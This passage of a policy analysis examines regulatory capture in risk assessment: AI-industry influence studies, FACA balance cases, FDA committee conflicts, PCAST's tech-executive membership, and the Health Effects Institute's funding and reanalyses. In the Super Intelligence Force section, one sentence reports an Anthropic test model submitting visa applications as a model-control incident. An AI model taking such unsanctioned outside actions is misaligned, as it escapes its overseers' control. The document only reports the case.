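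On the checklist, the group's actions strongly support the case for capture. ILSI had promoted the method, companies stood to gain from it, and people with a stake in its success helped to assess it. The evidence of a departure from EFSA's duty to protect health is much weaker. The limits on pesticides count against capture. The later review does too, but less heavily, because few people specialise in the method and the reviewers may have shared the original group's assumptions. EFSA had a serious problem with conflicts of interest, but the available evidence does not establish capture. A stronger case would need examples of chemicals that the threshold wrongly cleared, or a review in which toxicologists who had never worked on the method rejected it.

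### Channels of influence over AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to ask insiders about capture in American AI policy. It reports 17 interviews from January and February 2024, mainly with researchers and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer. None of the experts contacted for the study worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

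Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of industry influence. Experts named advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, information management in 9, and the status of industry figures and the media in 7 each. One British expert said companies could use workshops with officials to frame which AI harms are salient. Another expert argued that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they know more than their critics.

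Information overload came up in only one interview, so Wagner's version of information capture did not seem to worry these experts much. They were more concerned about what companies withheld, such as the contents of training data. The interviews partly supported Kwak's theory. Interviewees described officials who wanted to be close to famous chief executives, but none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as financial regulators had with banks.

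Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, which was Stigler's central concern. Interviewees also named 14 goals for regulation in the public interest. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but other goals ranged from community empowerment to competitiveness, so people could disagree about whether a future policy had been captured.

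The counts show how many interviews included a channel as an important one, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a decision. The sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a list may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues also left out ways in which industry influence might help the public. Their interviews are good evidence of what worried informed observers in early 2024, when there was not yet much American AI regulation to capture.

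Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, defined 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Even with a written guide, the two specialists who read each article separately found it difficult to agree. Before discussing their disagreements, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 sampled from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs. Some of their categories, such as a government "adopting industry framing", would also include officials who agreed with a company for their own reasons. Their list is more useful for finding cases to investigate than for deciding whether capture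 took place.

### Who gives regulators evidence about AI

If companies were flooding regulators with technical material, it might show up in public comments. US agencies regularly publish proposed rules or questions and invite anyone to respond in writing. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They used language models to extract the comments' citations and checked the results against a sample labelled by people.

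Businesses submitted more of these comments than any other group, but comments of equal length from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate that businesses did. Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone gave little support to the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence.

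Trade associations complicate this result because they often speak for businesses. They cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did, and government sources at more than twice the rate. Companies may leave the formal argument to their associations, so counting the two separately could understate what industry contributes.

Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. Of these, 13 were civil society groups, 10 were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. A regulator that wants to avoid relying on one side's evidence would need to check individual organisations, including charities and universities.

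Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. Tran and colleagues could not tell whether any citation changed an official's mind, and they did not examine how commenters used the sources. They also cite Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Officials may mention a company's comment mainly to protect a rule in court.

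Public comments also leave out private meetings and results that companies never publish. A developer's unreleased safety tests could matter more to a risk assessment than a hundred cited articles, but counting citations would not show that the developer withheld them.

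## Membership and conflicts of interest

A company can keep its test results private and still have an executive on the committee that assesses its technology. Through FACA, Congress tried to stop any one group from dominating such committees. The act, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), calls for members who are "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The balance must also suit "the functions to be performed", so a panel on bacteria in milk may reasonably have more microbiologists than dairy farmers. The act also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence by a special interest or by the official who appoints the members.

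Both clauses cover committees that the President or an agency creates, but only "to the extent they are applicable". FACA doesn't define "point of view" or specify how many seats any group should have, so the text gives judges little help in deciding whether a committee is balanced.

### Why courts rarely enforce the rule

*The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* (Walters, 2012) traces much of the difficulty to a 1989 case about a food safety committee at the Department of Agriculture. The committee had 18 members: six federal employees, six people who worked in the food industry, two academics, two state officials and two researchers at private firms. The consumer group Public Citizen argued that too many members had industry ties and that no member was a consumer representative with knowledge of public health. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of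 the suit, but each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion.

Judge Silberman thought courts should not hear such claims. He reasoned that people hold countless points of view and that it would be "quite artificial and arbitrary" for a judge to sort them into a few categories. He considered even "consumer representative" a political label, because it usually meant someone who wanted more regulation, and opponents of regulation also have theories about what is good for consumers. Judge Friedman was willing to review a committee's balance but would have left the appointing official wide discretion. Walters reads Friedman's standard as one a challenger could meet only if industry were the sole group represented.

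By 2012, two regional federal appeals courts treated the balance rule as unenforceable, and at least two others would hear a claim but deferred heavily to the agency. Walters proposed that, instead of counting members, judges check whether the committee's record deals with every relevant viewpoint, much as they already check an agency's reasons for a new rule. This would suit risk assessment quite well, since a critic could point to a risk that the record ignores. But a committee could probably pass this test by briefly summarising an objection and then dismissing it.

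In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises on vaccines, and chose replacements. Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026) reports that a federal court later found the new panel was probably not fairly balanced and blocked the appointments. The government appealed. Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the appeals court in October 2026 that the committee could not meet, because the judge might also block any new members. The ruling may be overturned, as one appeal judge said he could not tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

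The other case concerned the Climate Working Group, a small panel that the Energy Department assembled in 2025 as part of an effort to undo the government's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports that two environmental organisations sued, arguing that the group had worked in secret and was not fairly balanced. The judge ruled in January 2026 that FACA applied to the group but, according to the Climate Litigation Database, accepted the release of its documents as a sufficient remedy for the secrecy. The department had published the group's report long before the ruling.

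Neither remedy gives the public a balanced assessment. Blocking the appointments left the vaccine committee unable to work, and releasing the climate group's records added no new viewpoints to its report.

### Representatives and experts

A committee member can serve in one of two legal roles. A representative speaks for a company, a union or some other group, and is not expected to be impartial. A person appointed for expertise is supposed to give the government his or her own judgement, and usually serves as a "special government employee", a temporary role limited to 130 days of work in a year. Officials must review special government employees for conflicts of interest, but do not review representatives in the same way, because representatives are appointed to speak for an interest.

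An agency can avoid a conflict-of-interest review by wrongly classing an expert as a "representative". In 2004 GAO, the audit office of Congress, criticised agencies that had appointed some experts as representatives of their own fields, and the Office of Government Ethics agreed that this was inappropriate. A toxicologist doesn't speak for toxicology the way a trade association's delegate speaks for its members, and may have consulting contracts that nobody on the committee knows about.

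Whether a lobbyist may serve on a federal advisory committee can depend on the capacity in which they are appointed. President Obama told agencies in 2010 to stop appointing registered lobbyists to these committees. Several lobbyists sued, and in 2014 the administration relaxed the rule to let them serve as representatives of a client or group, though still not as individual experts.

Congress created the Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee in 2009 to advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Walters describes a committee of nine voting members, most of them health professionals, and three non-voting representatives of tobacco manufacturers and growers. The industry representatives could explain their products and argue their case, but they could not vote on the committee's advice.

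Experts with no ties to the regulated industry can still earn money from its opponents or competitors. Altria, the parent of Philip Morris USA, accused four voting members of FDA's tobacco advisory committee of bias because they had worked as expert witnesses against cigarette makers or as consultants to firms that sold treatments for quitting smoking. Two other tobacco companies sued. In 2014 a judge agreed that three members had conflicts of interest and barred FDA from using the committee's report on menthol cigarettes. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2016 because the companies had not shown an injury that entitled them to sue.

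### How a conflict waiver works

A federal criminal statute, section 208 of title 18, bars government employees from taking part in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or an employer. It covers special government employees but not representatives.

An expert joining a committee first files a financial disclosure, and an ethics official compares it with the subject of the meeting. If the expert's financial interests overlap with that subject, the expert can sell the asset, recuse themselves from the matter or ask for a waiver. On advisory committees, the appointing official can grant a waiver by certifying in writing that the need for the expert's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest. Another kind of waiver, open to any federal employee, requires a finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect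 the employee's work. In 2025, the White House granted David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, waivers covering his investments in digital assets and AI.

The official who appoints a member also judges whether that member is indispensable, and may have political reasons to say yes. In 2007, Congress limited the number of conflict-of-interest waivers FDA could grant. It removed the limit in 2012, partly because the agency had trouble finding qualified people to fill seats.

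Section 208 is also poorly suited to broad policy work because it covers only particular matters. Approving one drug is a particular matter, and so is a rule aimed at a small, identifiable industry, but advice about AI and the whole economy may be too general to count. When the law does apply, a standing exemption lets committee members work on matters that affect their employer only as one of a class of similar firms. The exemption does not cover shares in the employer, so a founder whose wealth is in company stock would need a waiver, while a salaried engineer might not.

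### The argument for industry members

The usual argument for including industry members on a committee has three premises: companies know things about their technology that nobody else knows, the committee cannot get that knowledge any other way, and the committee can manage the bias those members bring.

The claim that industry has unique knowledge is largely true for a new technology. Developers see the failures that occur before a product's release and know which tests they dropped, and outside researchers may hear about neither. But the people who know these things are usually engineers and security staff. A chief executive may understand the market well but have only a summary of what went wrong in testing. Knowledge also varies between firms, so a maker of computer chips can't necessarily explain how a language model behaves.

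It is much less clear that a committee needs industry members to obtain this knowledge. It can question company staff as witnesses, set up technical groups or give companies non-voting seats, as the tobacco committee did. Members do have some advantages over witnesses, although a seat does not oblige an executive to share trade secrets. Members can correct a mistake in a draft and mention a danger nobody thought to ask about, whereas witnesses tend to give prepared remarks and leave after an hour.

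A committee's ability to manage bias depends on how many members share it. Recusal works well when a committee of 12 is considering one company's drug and one member owns its stock. When nearly every member has a stake in the subject, recusal would leave too few members to write the report. Members can still disclose their interests, but disclosure only warns readers about the bias.

The argument is a good reason to hear from companies and a reasonable one to give them some seats. It is a much weaker reason to give them a majority, since a few well-chosen engineers could supply most of the knowledge.

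### How financial ties affected votes on drugs

The best measurements of bias come from FDA's drug advisory committees. When a company applies to sell a drug, FDA can put questions to a panel of outside experts, mostly doctors and researchers. A typical question is whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The experts vote in public, and FDA usually follows the majority but is not required to.

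*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest. Overall, 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict, but only 1% of members recused themselves. Nineteen percent of consulting arrangements exceeded $10,000, and 23% of research contracts and grants exceeded $100,000.

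Lurie and colleagues found only a weak relationship between certain kinds of conflict and votes. Excluding the conflicted voters would have lowered support for the drug under review at most meetings, but it would not have changed the majority at any of them.

Pham-Kanter (2014) used a larger sample in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions, from 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval (the sponsor) from members who also had ties to its competitors, and compared both groups with members who had no financial ties to the sponsor or its competitors.

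Her results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a vote for the sponsor between two groups. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a probability, assuming that a member without ties would have a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor. An odds ratio of 1.49 becomes 1.49 ÷ (1 + 1.49), or about 60%.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
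|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

Exclusive ties to the sponsor predicted votes in its favour, and a seat on its advisory board was the strongest predictor. Ties spread across rival companies had no clear effect (p = 0.48), but the data are compatible with a modest bias as well as with none. The advisory board estimate is probably imprecise, because few voters would have had that kind of tie.

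Money may not explain the whole difference. A company may invite a doctor onto its advisory board because the doctor already thinks well of its drugs, in which case the opinion came before the payment. The FDA had also excluded some people with serious conflicts before the meetings, so the figures cover only the ties it allowed.

The table also helps explain why the majorities in the 2006 study held. Suppose three members of a 12-person committee have ties only to the sponsor. Raising each one's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60% adds 0.3 yes votes on average, which rarely changes the outcome. If all 12 had such ties, the average gain would be 1.2 votes, so the same bias can matter much more when most members share it.

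These studies can't show who chose the question. FDA staff normally write it, and the experts vote on the drug they are given. A member might have persuaded an official months earlier to ask about short-term side effects but not long-term ones. Even an unbiased committee could then vote unanimously for the drug, and the voting record would show no sign of the member's influence. The drug studies are good evidence that some financial ties go with favourable judgements, but they provide little evidence of how those ties affect the agenda of a committee that decides which risks to examine.

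### The new members of PCAST

The White House named PCAST's first 13 members in March 2026, 14 months after the council was formally created. Seven of the members Taylor lists are leading figures at large computing companies: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies, David Friedberg works in agricultural technology, and Fred Ehrsam co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and now runs a neurotechnology company.

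The council's only university scientist is John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. He also co-founded a quantum computing company. Under Judge Friedman's demanding standard, his seat alone might defeat a claim that the council lacks balance.

Earlier councils had a quite different makeup. The counts in the first three rows of this table come from Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* and exclude the chairs.

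| Council | Members | University researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| Biden | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Trump, March 2026 | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| Trump, if researchers filled every remaining seat | 22 | 10 | 45% |

Taylor counts the first-term council slightly differently, with eight university scientists among the 15 people who served. The kind of industry member has also changed. Only two of the seven industry members were chief executives, and the others were heads of research or chief technology officers, who are more likely to know how their products fail.

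The last row is calculated from the order that created the council. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Scientific American that Trump could add as many as 11 people. But the order, as printed in the Federal Register, limits the council to 24 members, including the two co-chairs, which appears to leave nine places. If all nine went to university researchers, the council would have ten of them, the fewest on any council since 2001 apart from Trump's own, and industry would still have a majority.

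Critics of the appointments object to the lack of some expertise as well as to members' financial interests. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out that the list included no biologists. *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, examines each member's interests. Andreessen's firm has at least 125 AI investments, including a stake in OpenAI, and he gave $12.5 million to a pro-AI political group. Dell's company sold $30 billion worth of AI servers in its 2026 fiscal year. In December 2025, Huang urged lawmakers to oppose legislation that would have let states regulate AI. Even DeWitte, who builds nuclear reactors, has credited part of his company's success to AI's future electricity needs.

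This is strong evidence of conflicts of interest, and in one respect the conflicts are worse than those in the drug committees. A doctor with ties to several rival drug makers may have little reason to prefer one of them. The PCAST members' companies also compete, but many of them would lose from rules that slowed AI down, and competition does not cancel out that shared interest. The Revolving Door Project goes further and predicts that the council will favour policies that raise company profits. It published that prediction in May, before the council received its AI risk assignment, so it is not evidence of how members handled the assignment.

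Defenders emphasise the members' achievements. Sacks, named co-chair with Michael Kratsios, called them "thirteen of the world's most accomplished leaders in science and technology", according to MeriTalk's *Trump names tech executives to PCAST to shape federal tech science policy*. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates from MIT. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, praised Su and Martinis as outstanding. Evans, who neither attacked nor defended the choice, said a council's membership has always reflected the president's priorities, and that this one's expertise was narrowly focused on AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

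Another practical argument for including chief executives is that they can order staff to answer the council's questions, which a head of research may be unable to do. This would help most if the executives ran the companies with the most advanced models. Google and Meta both develop such models, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic is among the 13, so the council would have to ask those companies for information as an outsider.

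### The Super Intelligence Force and its three questions

The assignment came from the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. President Trump announced it in autumn 2026, after meeting with the heads of the largest American AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are defence undersecretary Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who was a managing partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm before joining the government.

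Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority. Because it is made up of government officials, it is also exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on balanced membership and public meetings. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has outside members and makes the work more visible to the public.

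Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that, according to the White House, the Force discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting where it adopted its charter and commissioned the PCAST report. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to report security breaches and other problems. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, so its leaders had a recent example of trouble with model control when they chose the questions.

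The Force chose to cover three areas (cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control). Omissions from the report can result from that choice and not only from having executives as members.

Job losses are the clearest example. When Kratsios announced the members, he said PCAST would focus on the opportunities and challenges that new technologies create for the American worker. The order that established the council also lists the American worker among its subjects. If the report leaves out unemployment, the remit will be the simplest explanation. Companies could have influenced that remit, perhaps at the meeting with the President, but there is no public evidence that they proposed the three areas.

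The remit includes biosecurity risks, but the membership is the likely weakness. Friedberg runs a company that modifies crops, which is useful experience, but he is not a specialist in dangerous pathogens. PCAST could make up for this with a technical group of outside biologists. If it does not, and the report covers biosecurity thinly, the members and co-chairs will be more to blame than the Force.

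The topic of model control and accountability is the best test of whether members' interests affect the council's advice. "Accountability" could mean that a developer must pay for the harm its model causes, or only that it must report incidents promptly. Several members would lose money if developers had to pay for harm, so a strong recommendation on liability would be good evidence of independence from industry, as the costly but correct ranking was in the earlier example. A high ranking for cybersecurity risk would be weaker evidence, since companies that sell secure computing to the government could profit from it.

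A dismissive report might also reflect the government's own opinion. In September 2026 Sacks suggested that fears of harm from AI were overblown and said, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The White House introduced the council in *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) as a way to "dismantle barriers to scientific progress". Sacks has been both an official and a technology investor, so it may be impossible to tell which role explains his support for a sentence in a report.

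Biden's council is a useful but imperfect comparison. Academics held most of its seats, and two of its three co-chairs, Frances Arnold and Maria Zuber, came from universities. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record that the AI report it considered in April 2024 was about using AI to speed up research. Despite its academic majority, the council did not make danger the main subject of that report. Academics also have interests of their own, since researchers benefit from new scientific tools and the money to buy them.

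PCAST's famous members may have less influence on its reports than they seem to. Scientific American reports that subcommittees do most of the council's work, and that staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center in Washington, largely prepare its reports. If that arrangement continues, analysts with no AI investments may write most of the first draft, though the members can still change it. If the draft were released, comparing it with the final text would show the members' influence better than a list of their shareholdings would.

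As of December 5, 2026, there was no public sign of further appointments or of the report. FACA requires the President or a delegate to tell Congress, within a year of receiving a public report from a presidential advisory committee, what action he proposes on its recommendations or why he proposes none.

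## Who pays for the assessment

The Energy Department pays PCAST's costs, so the companies whose executives sit on the council can't threaten its budget. Many other joint bodies rely on company money, and nearly all rely on somebody who could stop paying. The payer has more power if it can withdraw quickly and if the body couldn't carry on without the money.

| Way of paying | Who can withdraw the money | What weakens the threat |
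|---|---|---|
| Government appropriation | Legislators in the yearly budget, or officials who end a contract | A law that fixes the amount for several years |
| Equal public and private shares | Either side, usually at renewal | The other side keeps paying |
| Compulsory levy | Only the government or legislature, by changing the rules | Firms have no right to refuse |
| Membership dues | Each member, when its membership ends | Many members pay similar amounts |
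| Fee from the firm assessed | The firm, if it can choose another assessor | The law names one assessor |
| Donated staff or computing | The donor, often immediately | The body has staff and machines of its own |

A government appropriation, which pays for CAISSI, gives companies no control over the budget but leaves the body dependent on officials. The Multi-State ISAC, which warns state and local governments about cyberattacks, lost its federal funding in 2025. In May 2026 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, requested records on why EPA had ended a multi-year contract for a scientific report on the combined effects of toxic chemicals and other health threats. According to NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA's Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026), the agency gave no public notice or explanation. That account comes from EPA's critics, and the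 agency may have had a good reason, but because it was paying for the report, it could stop the work without disputing the contents.

A compulsory levy gives companies the least power. Gambling companies in Britain used to decide how much to donate to research on gambling harm and could choose the recipient from an approved list. Since April 2025 they have had to pay a levy at rates set in regulations. They can still lobby for a lower rate, but they can't punish a particular researcher by withholding money.

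Fees from the assessed firm are most dangerous when the firm can choose its assessor, because a strict assessor may lose the next job. Some reformers would therefore pay AI auditors from a common pool. Drug companies also pay fees to FDA, but they can't choose another assessor because only FDA can approve their products for the American market. Even so, FDA's power to collect these fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the agency negotiates targets with the industry, including how fast it will review applications.

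How much influence a member gains by paying dues depends on how evenly members share the cost. A center with 100 equal members loses 1% of its dues when one leaves, but if the largest bank pays 30%, the staff will probably give its requests priority. Donated help is easier to overlook because it may never appear in the budget. A company that lends five engineers to a testing body can recall them at short notice, and the body may have nobody else who can run the tests.

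### Sponsors and the choice of questions

Health research provides most of the evidence on how sponsors use this power. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that companies tended to favour work on products and activities they could sell. The other 17 drew on internal company documents, which described efforts to steer whole fields towards topics that supported the companies' legal and political positions.

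Another study by Fabbri and colleagues examined research projects that the food industry had sponsored. About 40% concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Even if every project were accurate, a committee that reviewed them to rank the causes of obesity could be misled, because it would find four times as much research on exercise as on processed food. The same article describes a 2006 overview of drug trials, in which most of the company-funded ones compared a drug with a placebo or with the company's own products. Such trials don't test whether a competitor's older drug works better.

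A comparison of topics can't show whether the money changed anyone's plans, because a soft drink company may simply pick researchers who already study exercise. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether business skews academic agendas and relied on case studies, surveys and interviews. Researchers may not notice such an influence on their own work. The internal documents are better evidence of intent, but they come from companies whose files became public, often through lawsuits, and those companies may be unusually bad.

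Sponsorship is also associated with different answers to the same question. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 such reviews. Of the 31 by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). When the analysis accounted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review status, industry ties were the only factor that clearly predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88 (95% confidence interval 16 to 477). The size of the effect is very uncertain, but even the low end of that range is very large.

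The corresponding ratio for FDA committee members with ties only to the drug's sponsor was 1.49. The comparison is rough because the questions were so different. One likely reason for the gap is that FDA screened its committee members, whereas tobacco companies could hire anyone they liked, including people who already agreed with them.

The effect is sometimes smaller. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded nutrition studies reported 3.2% more positive findings than other studies.

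### How the Health Effects Institute is organised

The Health Effects Institute, which EPA and vehicle makers fund, is the leading example of a joint body that kept its funders away from its results. The funders help suggest research questions, but other people choose and judge the studies.

The process starts with a research plan every five years. Staff consult the sponsors, other companies and agencies, campaign groups and academics. A committee of scientists decides the priorities. The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) gives five criteria for choosing topics, including importance for public health and relevance to coming regulation.

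The research committee then writes a call for proposals. Sponsors may comment on the draft, but they can't apply for the money or take part in choosing who gets it. Outside experts score the applications, the committee recommends the best, and the board of directors approves them. When a study ends, a separate review committee examines the report and publishes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. This is useful because the people who chose a study have a reason to think it went well. The institute publishes all the results, favourable or not, and takes no position on policy.

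Employees of sponsors can't serve on either committee, and directors can't be affiliated with a sponsor. But the sponsors approve the directors, so they can object to a candidate before any research begins. The Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* also allow some exceptions. A sponsor's employee with special expertise may visit a laboratory to check on a study or act as an outside reviewer of a special report. Sponsors' staff may also sit on committees that advise on new technologies and have no role in selecting or reviewing studies.

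### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

The institute's best-known test involved two studies of fine particles, specks of soot and other matter small enough to reach deep into the lungs. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, it found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A 1995 study used American Cancer Society records on about 550,000 adults from 1982 to 1989. It found that the death rate was 17% higher in the areas with the most fine particles than in those with the fewest.

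EPA relied heavily on both studies in 1997, when it set its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups, including car makers, disputed the science, and they and their allies in Congress demanded the underlying data. But the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis, which would check the results without giving the critics the participants' records. Harvard and the American Cancer Society both agreed to open their data to a team that the institute would select.

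The institute appointed a panel of outside scientists to oversee the work and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa. The team began with an audit, comparing samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates with the computer files and then recalculating the published results. It found a few mistakes, including one that had cut short the follow-up of some participants in the Six Cities study, but correcting them hardly changed the estimates.

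The team then tested whether the association held under different statistical models and after adding information that the original researchers had left out, such as more detail on participants' exposure to dust and fumes at work. For the Cancer Society data, it also tested whether characteristics of the cities, including income, climate, population change and other pollutants, could explain the association. Krewski and colleagues reported in 2000 that the link between fine particles and deaths held in most of these tests.

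The reanalysis didn't confirm everything. Adding sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, to the analysis weakened the link with particles in the Cancer Society data, so particles might not have been the only pollutant responsible. The risk also appeared to be concentrated among people with less education, and nobody knew why. Because the reanalysis used the same people, it couldn't remove any bias in how the original researchers recruited them.

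The result hurt industry, one of the institute's two groups of funders, so it is good evidence that industry had not captured the institute. It is much weaker evidence that the institute was independent of government, because EPA needed the studies to withstand scrutiny.

In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University, whose work the institute had funded, discovered that a default setting in their statistical software had exaggerated the effect of particles on daily deaths. Their estimate of the increase in deaths for each extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air fell from 0.41% to 0.27%, and another method gave 0.21%. The institute had outside scientists review new analyses of this and other studies, and published the analyses in 2003. EPA was revising its particle limits at the time and had to wait for the corrected figures. The link between particles and deaths remained,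 but the correction was awkward for EPA, which provided half the institute's funding.

### Criticisms and present funding

Some critics never accepted the reanalysis because the public still couldn't see the data. In 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed EPA for data from the same two studies. Separately, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Reported Outlays Under EPA Grant R828112-01 Health Effects Institute* (2005) questioned $2,009,473 of costs because the institute had not kept the documents to support them. This was an administrative failure, but it has no bearing on whether the findings were biased.

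The agenda is a more serious concern. The institute uses its five-year plan to seek the next five years of funding, so it has a reason to consider what sponsors will want to fund. The draft of the current plan, the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2024), included a theme called "Reducing Environmental Inequities", under which it proposed to assess whether environmental justice spending under two of President Biden's laws was having the desired effect. The final version renamed the theme "Advancing Environmental Health of Communities", dropped the proposed assessment, and mostly replaced "historically marginalized communities" with "rural and urban communities".

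President Trump returned to office between the two versions and began closing federal environmental justice programs. The timing suggests that the institute was anticipating its largest funder's wishes, much as New Haven's mayor guessed what the Citizens Action Commission would accept. Comparing the versions therefore gives reasonable evidence of political caution, but it is poor evidence of political control because there is no public evidence that EPA asked for the changes. The institute had also warned in the draft that the plan was too ambitious for any single organisation, and it had invited comments from everyone. Much of the research survived under the new title, including work on communities with high exposure to pollution.

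EPA's contribution to the core air pollution program has shrunk by 40%, before adjusting for inflation. The agency gave $25 million for 2015–2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), and the same amount for April 2020 to March 2025, according to EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*. The current grant is $15 million for September 2025 to August 2030, according to HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards.

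EPA's current grant comes from its Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the vehicle emission rules. The agency's research office funded the earlier grants, but EPA broke it up in 2025, as E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reported. An office that pays for research on its own rules has more at stake in the results than a separate research office does.

Whether EPA and industry still pay equal shares depends on which EPA grants are counted. EPA's air pollution grants to the Health Effects Institute fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million, according to the institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). But EPA also paid $5.1 million for the institute's separate research on energy, which brought the agency's share of total revenue to 56%, compared with about 40% for industry.

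The institute has little money in reserve if either side leaves. Its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years. Donors had restricted the use of most of that, so the institute could freely spend only $2.1 million, enough for about seven weeks.

### The tobacco industry's research committee

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee was another research body presented as independent that was not. On December 15, 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, alarmed by two studies linking smoking to lung cancer. PBS's *A Council of War* recounts that they formed the committee with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. They announced it the following January in a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", with a respected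 scientist in charge and an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

The government had no part in the committee, so it was not a joint assessment body. But it had a board of scientists who recommended grants, which is one of the main protections of the Health Effects Institute. The companies apparently respected the board's choices. *Tobacco Industry Group Gives Research Grants*, an undated newspaper clipping, reports that the committee had funded every grant the board recommended and that its research fund had reached $6.25 million.

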